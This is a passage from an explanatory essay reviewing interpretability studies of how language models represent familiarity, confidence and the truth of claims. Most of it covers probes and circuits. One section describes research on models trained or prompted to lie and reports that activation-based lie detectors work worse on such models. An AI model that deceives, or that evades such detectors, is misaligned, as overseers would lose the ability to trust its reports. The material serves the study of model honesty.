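$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that was active for 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find general features rather than ones specific to athletes or songs, they ranked each feature by its worst score across the four entity types. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers. One of them was active for the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelled "Michael Joordan", and a nonexistent Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

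Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller model. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature instead made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. These interventions were large, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own. Refusals also fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, which is better evidence of how the model normally works. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

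The same features also affect the recall circuit. Some heads that extract attributes attend more to the names of known entities, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for those names. An unfamiliar name can therefore reduce extraction as well as increase refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these features are a form of self-knowledge, in which a model represents what it is able to recall. They add that this need not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. Even on this reading, the features do not amount to a verdict on a triple. The contrast is between

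$$K(s) \quad \text{and} \quad V(s, r, o)$$

where $K$ is familiarity with the subject and $V$ is a verdict on the whole claim. Familiarity with Beats Music is the same whether the prompt goes on to name Apple or Google, so it can't accept one and reject the other. It doesn't settle whether the model has stored the owner either, since a model can recognize a company without having learned who bought it. Known-entity features clearly guide later processing, as the fifth test of judgment requires, but they fail the tests that ask for a response to the stated object and a verdict that can come out either way.

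The researchers also looked for a signal closer to the answer. In a smaller conversational Gemma model, they found a feature that is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activation at the end of the question distinguished upcoming wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73. By then the model has processed both the subject and the relation, so the feature could reflect more than familiarity with a name. But the model has not yet stated an object at that point, and the test did not separate associated errors from other errors.

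### Refusal as the default

Work at Anthropic shows how familiarity can control whether a model answers at all. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced a method that replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and then graphs which features influence which. Because the graph describes the substitute, researchers have to confirm its connections by intervening on the original model. Anthropic researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's conversational models.

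When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". The graphs suggest that refusal is the default in both cases. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. It also receives input from features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active by default too. Both groups stay active for Batkin, but for Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress them, so Haiku can name the sport.

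Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Weakening them sometimes made it begin its answers about Jordan with words like "Hypothetical". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. The other effects needed unusually strong changes, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

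The arrangement goes wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active and blocking the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had also declined, without intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

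The paper's title is about deep learning, Karpathy's field, so this looks like an associated hallucination, though nobody seems to have checked it with the attention test that Cheang and colleagues used. The example also suggests why refusal training generalizes poorly to such errors. If familiarity switches refusal off, the model will be least likely to refuse where associated errors are most common.

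The Karpathy case suggests that the "known answer" features respond at least partly to the name, although their label seems to refer to a particular question. They would be a better guide to whether the model had the fact if they responded to the subject and relation together. Even a perfect signal of this kind would support only the claim that the model can answer the question, not the claim that its answer is true. Haiku could very reliably detect which questions it can answer and still need a further step to reject "tennis" as Jordan's sport.

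### Confidence from the same parts of the network

Confidence looks more like judgment than familiarity does, because people hold judgments with more or less confidence. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's confidence comes from the same parts of the network as its answers. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, most of which mainly test factual recall.

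The researchers measured confidence with a probe for "the probability that I know", or P(IK). The model answered each question 32 times, and they computed the share of correct answers. They trained the probe to predict this share from the model's last layer at the end of the question. If the model answers a question correctly 47 percent of the time, the ideal probe output is 0.47.

The researchers next damaged the network in various places and checked whether accuracy and the probe's output changed together. For causal tracing, they corrupted selected words of the question with zeros instead of random noise. If confidence and answers share the same circuits, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

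$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the correct first token and $p$ is the probe's output. Suppose corruption lowers the probe's output from 0.9 to 0.3 and a restoration brings it halfway back, to 0.6. If the probability of the correct token fell from 0.7 to 0.1, it should also recover halfway, to 0.4. On a sample of 100 CounterFact questions, this rule explained more than 60 percent of the variation in most cases.

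Teplica and colleagues also removed whole attention or MLP layers by setting their outputs to zero. When they removed one layer at a time, changes in the probe predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though the fit was typically looser, explaining a median of 33 percent of the variation. Removing random groups of layers gave similar results. They conclude that the components behind answers and confidence were "largely, albeit not entirely, the same", and that a model's representation of confidence may come mainly from introspection on how it answers.

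Someone who thinks that recall is judgment can cite this as support. On their view, recall produces the object and the confidence together, so there is no reason to expect a separate module that inspects each answer. People don't usually recall the name of their home town and then separately check how sure they are.

But shared components are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Suppose a probe predicted whether the subject of a question is a company. Erasing the name "Beats Music" would ruin both that prediction and the answer, and restoring the name would repair both, although being a company has nothing to do with confidence. Teplica and colleagues also point out that removing certain layers can damage a model's language in general. So almost any probe applied to the same question is likely to depend on some of the components that produce the answer.

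The tracing analysis also excluded questions for which the correct token had a probability of 5 percent or less. This was reasonable because there was hardly any correct answer to trace, but it removed the cases where a model is confidently wrong. In some of these cases, the probe seemed to trace the path to the model's incorrect answer. A model could have this kind of confidence in an associated hallucination as easily as in a fact.

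The probe estimates a property of a question. It gives one number for the subject and relation before any object appears, but a verdict on a claim has to depend on the object. Suppose the probe gives 0.95 for "Who owns Beats Music?" and the model retrieves "Apple". A model that judged claims accordingly would accept "Apple" and reject "Google", so the same high confidence would have to support opposite verdicts. As the ingredient view holds, a retrieved object and a measure of confidence are useful for judging a claim, but the network still has to compare the retrieved object with the stated one.

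It is also uncertain how much a model uses the information that a probe can read. *U-Space* (2026) separates uncertainty into a part that a model could put into words and a part that it may not be able to. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 percent accuracy, averaged over the two types, but the model declined to answer only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable ones.

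## Probing for signals that separate true claims from false ones

Familiarity with a name and confidence about a question both arise before the model has a claim to assess. To look for a judgment about a whole claim, researchers instead give the model a complete statement, such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple." Information only moves forward through the text, so only the vectors at "Apple" and the full stop can reflect whether Apple is the right owner. They then train a probe to predict from these vectors whether the statement is true.

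### How to train a truth probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. (The same two philosophers later proposed the four criteria for belief.) Researchers collect statements whose truth values they know, run each one through the model, and save one vector per statement, usually from the last token. The probe receives the vectors and the labels but never the text. In its simplest form it computes

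$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the saved vector, $\sigma$ here turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$. The vector $\theta$ is the truth direction. The further $x$ lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

Training finds the difference between the vectors that best predicts the labels. That difference may be truth or something else that the true statements in the sample happen to share.

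Azaria and Mitchell (2023) described an early probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They tested Facebook's OPT-6.7b on 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Their probe was a small neural network rather than a single direction. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth to see whether it had learned something more general than facts about particular subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a LLaMA model of about 33 billion parameters, and their probes classified between 69 and 88 percent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

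### True text and probable text

A probe could reach such accuracy by detecting how probable the text is. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but "France" is also the most likely ending. Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of three LLaMA-2 models, to separate truth from probability.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the network might store a judgment of whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:", and replaced single activations with ones from a run in which the city was Toronto. As expected, activations at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt influenced whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". Activations at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop, also influenced the answer. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes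 on these end-of-statement activations, using plain statements without asking the model to judge them.

Negated statements separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 across the affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 across the negated ones. For translations of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

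As a further control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes could classify the Spanish translations, but did worse than chance on sets where true statements tend to be improbable. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements must therefore be using something other than text probability. They also trained probes on number comparisons using both "larger" and "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, these probes classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly, although the comparisons and translations share almost no wording.

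All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the study can't separate truth from being commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this.

### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly. The "wider training" columns are for new probes that were also trained on affirmative statements about the tested subject and negated statements about the other subject.

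| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, wider training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and most of the original probes scored lower. The retrained probes also did poorly, even though their training included the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

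On the association-only view, the obvious candidate for this feature is how well the subject and object go together. A probe that responds only to this and ignores the word "not" would give "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation the same score, so every correct answer on the affirmative statements would become a mistake on the negated ones. Accuracy of 82 percent would drop to 18 percent. The actual figure was around 40 percent, so association alone explains why accuracy fell below 50 percent but not why it stayed well above 18 percent.

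Levinstein and Herrmann admit that more training examples with negation would probably produce better probes. They doubt that this would solve the problem, since a classifier can always learn a pattern that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere.

### Separating truth from fit

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, reply that the probes failed because they mixed up two directions. They model the vector for a statement about some topic as

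$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector for the topic. The number $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ separates true from false whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ also separates them, but in reverse order for negated statements.

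Writing out the four cases makes it easier to interpret $t_P$:

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 whenever Paris and France appear together and −1 whenever Paris and Japan do. So $t_P$ encodes whether the object fits the subject, and $t_G$ encodes whether the whole sentence is true. Geach pointed out this difference: "Paris is not in France" contains the claim that Paris is in France without asserting it. A network that only associated words could have $t_P$, but it would need to take account of "not" to have $t_G$.

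The model also predicts when a probe will fail. Among affirmative statements, the true and false averages differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, and among negated ones they differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. If the probe uses the affirmative difference as its truth direction, its ability to separate negated statements depends on

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

The probe transfers to negated statements when the truth signal is stronger than the fit signal. If the two are equally strong, the probe can only guess. If the fit signal is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

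Bürger and colleagues tested this mainly on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 chat model, at layer 12 of 32. The general direction separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics absent from the training data, a classifier based on this direction was 94 percent accurate, and an ordinary linear probe did equally well when trained on both affirmative and negated statements. The direction also separated true from false statements when they were joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German.

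After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the vectors, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Other features in the vectors evidently track truth within a single topic, so Levinstein and Herrmann's worry could still apply to any probe with narrow training.

### Fit appears in earlier layers than truth

Measuring a single layer gives an incomplete picture because the balance between the two directions changes across layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers,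 the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive one was weakening. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the formula, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should get negated ones backwards at layer 7 and improve in later layers. As predicted, in layers 4 to 10 such a probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements about cities but was nearly perfect on affirmative ones. In the middle layers it worked on both.

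Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity, but fit between subject and object is a better description. The early probes separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", which have the same polarity, so they can't be detecting polarity alone. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a similar shift across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, and suggested that the early feature might be something like "close association".

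We would expect this order if the ingredient view were right, with the network first registering whether the object fits and then taking the rest of the sentence into account. But the probes show only when each signal becomes readable, not whether the network computes the later one from the earlier one.

Depth also can't explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. The choice of model may explain it better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on eight Llama models using affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the probes failed on all six topics. They worked on four topics with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues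 conclude that weaker models don't represent truth consistently across negation, and that no probe could therefore have found a single direction in them. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard.

Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, and the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The direction therefore comes from the model's training.

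### Counting, arithmetic and being asked

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions work best when deciding whether a statement is true takes only recall. One of their harder tasks uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe does well when the list has only two cities, which a model can check separately, but with five the model has to keep a count. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. One trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the information was there, but along a different direction.

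Probes had the same limits on arithmetic. Those trained on equations with one operation got much worse with two or three, and those trained on two operations still did poorly on three. However, a layer 25 probe trained on single operations such as "37 + 15 = 52" did generalize to the simple factual statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96. An equation has no subject with stored attributes, as a statement about Paris does, so whatever this probe detects is more general than a link between a name and its attributes.

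The truth direction also changes when the prompt asks whether a claim is correct. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost at right angles, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. In terms of Frege's distinction between grasping a thought and judging it, the plain statement may produce a representation of the claim, and the question may trigger a separate evaluation. The directions could also differ because the question changes a great deal about what the network has to do next. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyze the model's answers, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

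### Truth and the expected answer

Labels can be ambiguous even when they are perfectly accurate. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on these conversations could be tracking either. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, and the two readings make contrary predictions:

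$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the game with rewards, a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth in rival conversations. A probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on the same activations, which made it look as if the model had stopped representing the true value. The first probe had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu doesn't attribute the whole gain to the mix of conversations. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it rather than anything the model recalled.

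A version of this ambiguity affects ordinary truth probes. In a set of well-known facts, the true object is nearly always the one the model would produce, so labeling statements by whether they are true gives almost the same labels as labeling them by whether they match the model's answer. Statements for which the two labels differ are more informative.

One way to get such statements is to study models that lie. Bürger and colleagues had a model play roles such as an estate agent who hides a termite problem, and their classifier distinguished clear lies from clear truths with 94 percent accuracy. Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026) used a harder test, with 13 models trained to say the opposite of a hidden belief. Cooney verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only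 instructed to lie. A judge that read the reasoning remained accurate, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appear there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

### Recognizing answers the model never gives

Completion and truth also come apart when a model fails to produce a fact that its activations nevertheless support. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for such cases with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with the help of the model. Knowledge is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

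$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\bigl(S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\bigr)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages $K_q$ over all wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations gives a higher average $K_q$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

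Gekhman and colleagues asked three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then compared a linear probe on the question and answer with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The probe outperformed the external scores for every model and relation. It beat the best external score by 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

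In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2 percent when the answer's generation probability also had to be below 1 percent. These cases help show whether the probe detects correct answers or just answers the model expects. The correct examples in its training were all the model's own preferred answers, so it could have learned to detect those. But it would then have had no reason to favor an answer that the model almost never gives.

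One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma scored the candidates as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
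| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The generation probability ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its highest score is 0.465, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 would reject every answer in the table, including both correct ones. Gekhman and colleagues' definition still counts this as full knowledge because it considers only the order of the scores. To amount to a judgment, the model's internal state would also have to separate the answers the model accepts from those it rejects. A classifier that allows only "true" and "false" has a related weakness, since it must assign one of them even if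 the model has stored nothing relevant. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticizes the assumptions behind existing probes and uses a classifier with more than two categories.

### False statements with familiar objects

Negation tests whether a signal depends on the whole sentence, but a signal could pass that test and still rest on association. Suppose a network measures how strongly the subject and object are associated and reverses the result when it encounters "not". It would correctly classify "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" as true. But it would also classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, because Sydney is strongly associated with Australia, and would classify the negation as false.

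The standard datasets contain few deliberate tests of whether a signal tracks truth or only association. Marks and Tegmark chose the false country for each city at random, in proportion to how often the countries occurred in the true statements, which produced sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They also gave half of their Spanish words random translations. A signal that detects only association could still classify such statements with high accuracy.

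Wrong answers sampled from the model are a harder test, because they are plausible given what the model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 1,000 samples. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3 percent of questions, but the answer the probe scored highest was correct for only 23.7 percent. For nearly half of the questions with a correct answer available, the probe scored a wrong answer highest. The Volvo example shows that the probe can rank the correct answer above a wrong one that is strongly associated with the question, but these results suggest that it often fails to do so.

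Bao and colleagues ran a similar test with trivia questions and a probe trained on simple statements. Of the answers they sampled from Llama-3.1-8B, 55.3 percent were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of all answers, and 64.1 percent of those were correct. From these figures one can work out how often it accepted a wrong answer:

$$\frac{0.803 \times (1 - 0.641)}{1 - 0.553} \approx 0.65$$

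It accepted about 65 percent of wrong answers and 93 percent of correct ones. On curated statements, similar probes were close to perfect.

Neither result isolates the effect of association, because some of the wrong answers were probably guesses with no link to the subject, and the model may not have stored the right answer to some questions. The pattern is still consistent with the weak detection of associated hallucinations in the last section. A cleaner test would use facts that the model demonstrably knows and score three objects for the same subject, such as Canberra, Sydney and Oslo as the capital of Australia. Sydney should score about as low as Oslo if the signal tracks truth, but close to Canberra if it tracks association.

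### Truth directions and the five tests

Truth directions do better on the tests of judgment than anything in the recall circuit. In Marks and Tegmark's data, each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, so a probe that responded only to the city would be right half the time. The signal clearly responds to the stated object and can indicate either true or false. Whether it holds across wordings and negation depends on the model and the layer. The direction also changes when a prompt asks for a verdict, which counts against calling the signal a judgment.

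Whether a probe avoids accepting incompatible claims depends partly on its accuracy. A city can't be in both France and Japan, so a probe that accepts both statements has made at least one mistake, and a nearly perfect probe will rarely do so. Accuracy on easy claims like these doesn't stop a probe from accepting incompatible claims on harder questions. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave "True" a 98 percent probability both for the claim that BMW Group produced the vehicle and for the claim that Volvo Buses did. Those probabilities come from the model's output, not from a truth direction, but they are a reason not to assume that a state which accepts claims one at a time also compares them.

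The best evidence that the signal guides later processing comes from interventions. Marks and Tegmark gave the models Spanish translations followed by "This statement is:" and measured $D$, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They then added the truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements, and computed how much of the gap between false and true statements this closed:

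$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations gave 0.85 when added to false statements. Subtracting it from true statements gave 0.97 for the opposite change. The probes had learned the direction from plain statements about cities, yet it changed the model's explicit verdicts about Spanish words. This is some evidence that the states the model forms when it reads a statement contribute to its verdict when someone asks whether the statement is true.

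The method for finding the direction made a large difference. Marks and Tegmark had subtracted the average vector of false statements from that of true ones. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a linear probe, gave only 0.33 and 0.52 in the same model, although it classified the statements about as well. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the direction the model uses.

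The control for text probability was less reassuring here than for classification. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text gave 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because truth and probability were closely correlated in the Spanish translations, which were all affirmative. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would better separate truth from probability. Bürger and colleagues list interventions on their two directions as future work, and Bao and colleagues do not settle the direction's causal role.

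The output in these experiments was also just the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". Changing it is closer to changing a judgment than making "Apple" less probable would be, but it is still a change in one predicted word. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example is a stricter test, because the shifted state has to alter a choice that depends on the fact.

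## Small trained models that compare a recalled object with a stated one

Probes can detect a signal in a large model that separates true claims from false ones, but they don't show how the model produces it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied this mechanism in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* by training networks small enough that the researchers could read it from the weights. In these networks, the truth signal comes from comparing the object the network recalls with the object stated in the text.

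### Why predicting text can reward tracking truth

The text used to train language models isn't labeled as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that tracking truth still helps a model predict the next token, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim next that the Earth is flat. A model that detects that the first claim is false can better predict the second.

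Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed a related idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Reliable sources on different subjects may share features, such as a formal style, and a model could learn to recognize this shared "persona". To test this, they trained small networks on arithmetic equations that each began with the name of one of four invented speakers. Every operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, so one speaker might answer 5 for 3 and 2 while another answered 1.

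In one version of the data, two speakers nearly always used the correct meanings and the other two rarely did. A probe could then predict whether the network would complete an equation correctly. Prediction was harder when each speaker was reliable about different operators. The probe used activations at the equals sign, before any result appeared, so it could detect how reliable the speaker was likely to be but not whether a stated result was right. The text in the 2025 study has no speakers or styles, so the only sign that a sequence is unreliable is an object that doesn't match its subject.

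To find out whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 112,276 event mentions labeled by whether the text presents the event as having happened, possibly happened or not happened. They kept the 71,274 training mentions with a "certain" label, which came from 2,913 documents. About 2.09 percent of these were "certain-false". If the certain-false mentions were spread at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

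This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because "certain-false" marks an event that the text denies, whether or not the text is accurate. Li and colleagues had annotators rely only on the text, so the true sentence "Apple did not sell Beats Music" contains a certain-false event, and a confident lie that a sale took place contains a certain-true one. The result suggests that denials cluster, which could happen in entirely accurate documents. The documents also come from Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. A better test would need text with many false claims, labelled using outside knowledge.

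### How much a model gains

The artificial text consists of sequences $x\ y\ x'\ y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are their stated objects. One sequence could be "France Paris Japan Tokyo", where "France" stands for the phrase "the capital of France is". Each subject $x$ has one correct object, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ a sequence is true and both objects are correct. Otherwise it is false, and both objects are drawn at random from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible objects. A randomly drawn object may happen to be correct, but this is rare when $\mathcal{A}$ is large.

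Suppose a network has memorized every correct object and now has to predict $y'$. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct object a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest evenly. For a large set of objects, its average loss is

$$-\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

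If the network knows whether the sequence is true, it has no loss on true sequences. On false ones it can only guess, at a loss of $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, so its average loss is $(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$. The difference between the two averages is what the network gains by tracking truth:

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This quantity is the binary entropy of $\rho$. With logarithms to base 2, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the sequences are true. When 99 percent are true, the gain is only about 0.08 bits per sequence.

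### How the recalled and stated objects cancel

The simplest network in the study has one attention layer with one head and no MLP. Its attention gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained only the value matrix $W$, which determines what attention adds to the residual stream for each token it attends to. Each token has an input vector $e$, which represents it as part of the text so far, and an output vector $u$, which raises its score as the next token. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

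After training, the matrix had roughly this structure, with all four coefficients positive:

$$W e_x = \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \alpha_1 e_x$$

$$W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

The first line describes how attention reads a subject. For "France", it adds the output direction of "Paris", the recalled object, and subtracts the input direction of "France". The second line describes how attention reads a stated object. For "Rome", it adds the input direction of "Italy", the subject "Rome" belongs to, and subtracts the output direction of "Rome".

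Any later token that attends to both the subject and the object receives the sum of these contributions. With all coefficients set to 1, a true and a false pair compare as follows:

| | France, Paris | France, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Added for the subject | $u_{\text{Paris}} - e_{\text{France}}$ | $u_{\text{Paris}} - e_{\text{France}}$ |
| Added for the stated object | $e_{\text{France}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$ | $e_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$ |
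| Sum | 0 | $u_{\text{Paris}} - e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$ |
| Squared length of the sum | 0 | 4 |

For the true pair, everything cancels. For the false pair, four directions at right angles remain, each contributing 1 to the squared length. With other coefficients the cancellation may be incomplete, but the false pair still leaves a longer vector than the true one. The difference in squared length is

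$$2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

This expression fits the view that recall is an ingredient of judgment, because the signal in this network requires both recall and subtraction. The coefficient $\beta_1$ gives the strength of recall from subject to object, and $\alpha_2$ gives the strength from object to subject. If both were zero, true and false pairs would leave vectors of the same length. The same would happen if the network recalled perfectly but subtracted nothing, because $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2$ would then be zero.

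Recall in one direction would be enough, since $2\beta_1\beta_2$ remains positive when $\alpha_2$ is zero. This matters for real facts, which often can't be reversed. Every object in the artificial data belongs to exactly one subject, but Apple owns many companies, so "Apple" alone doesn't identify Beats Music.

### From a difference in length to a truth direction

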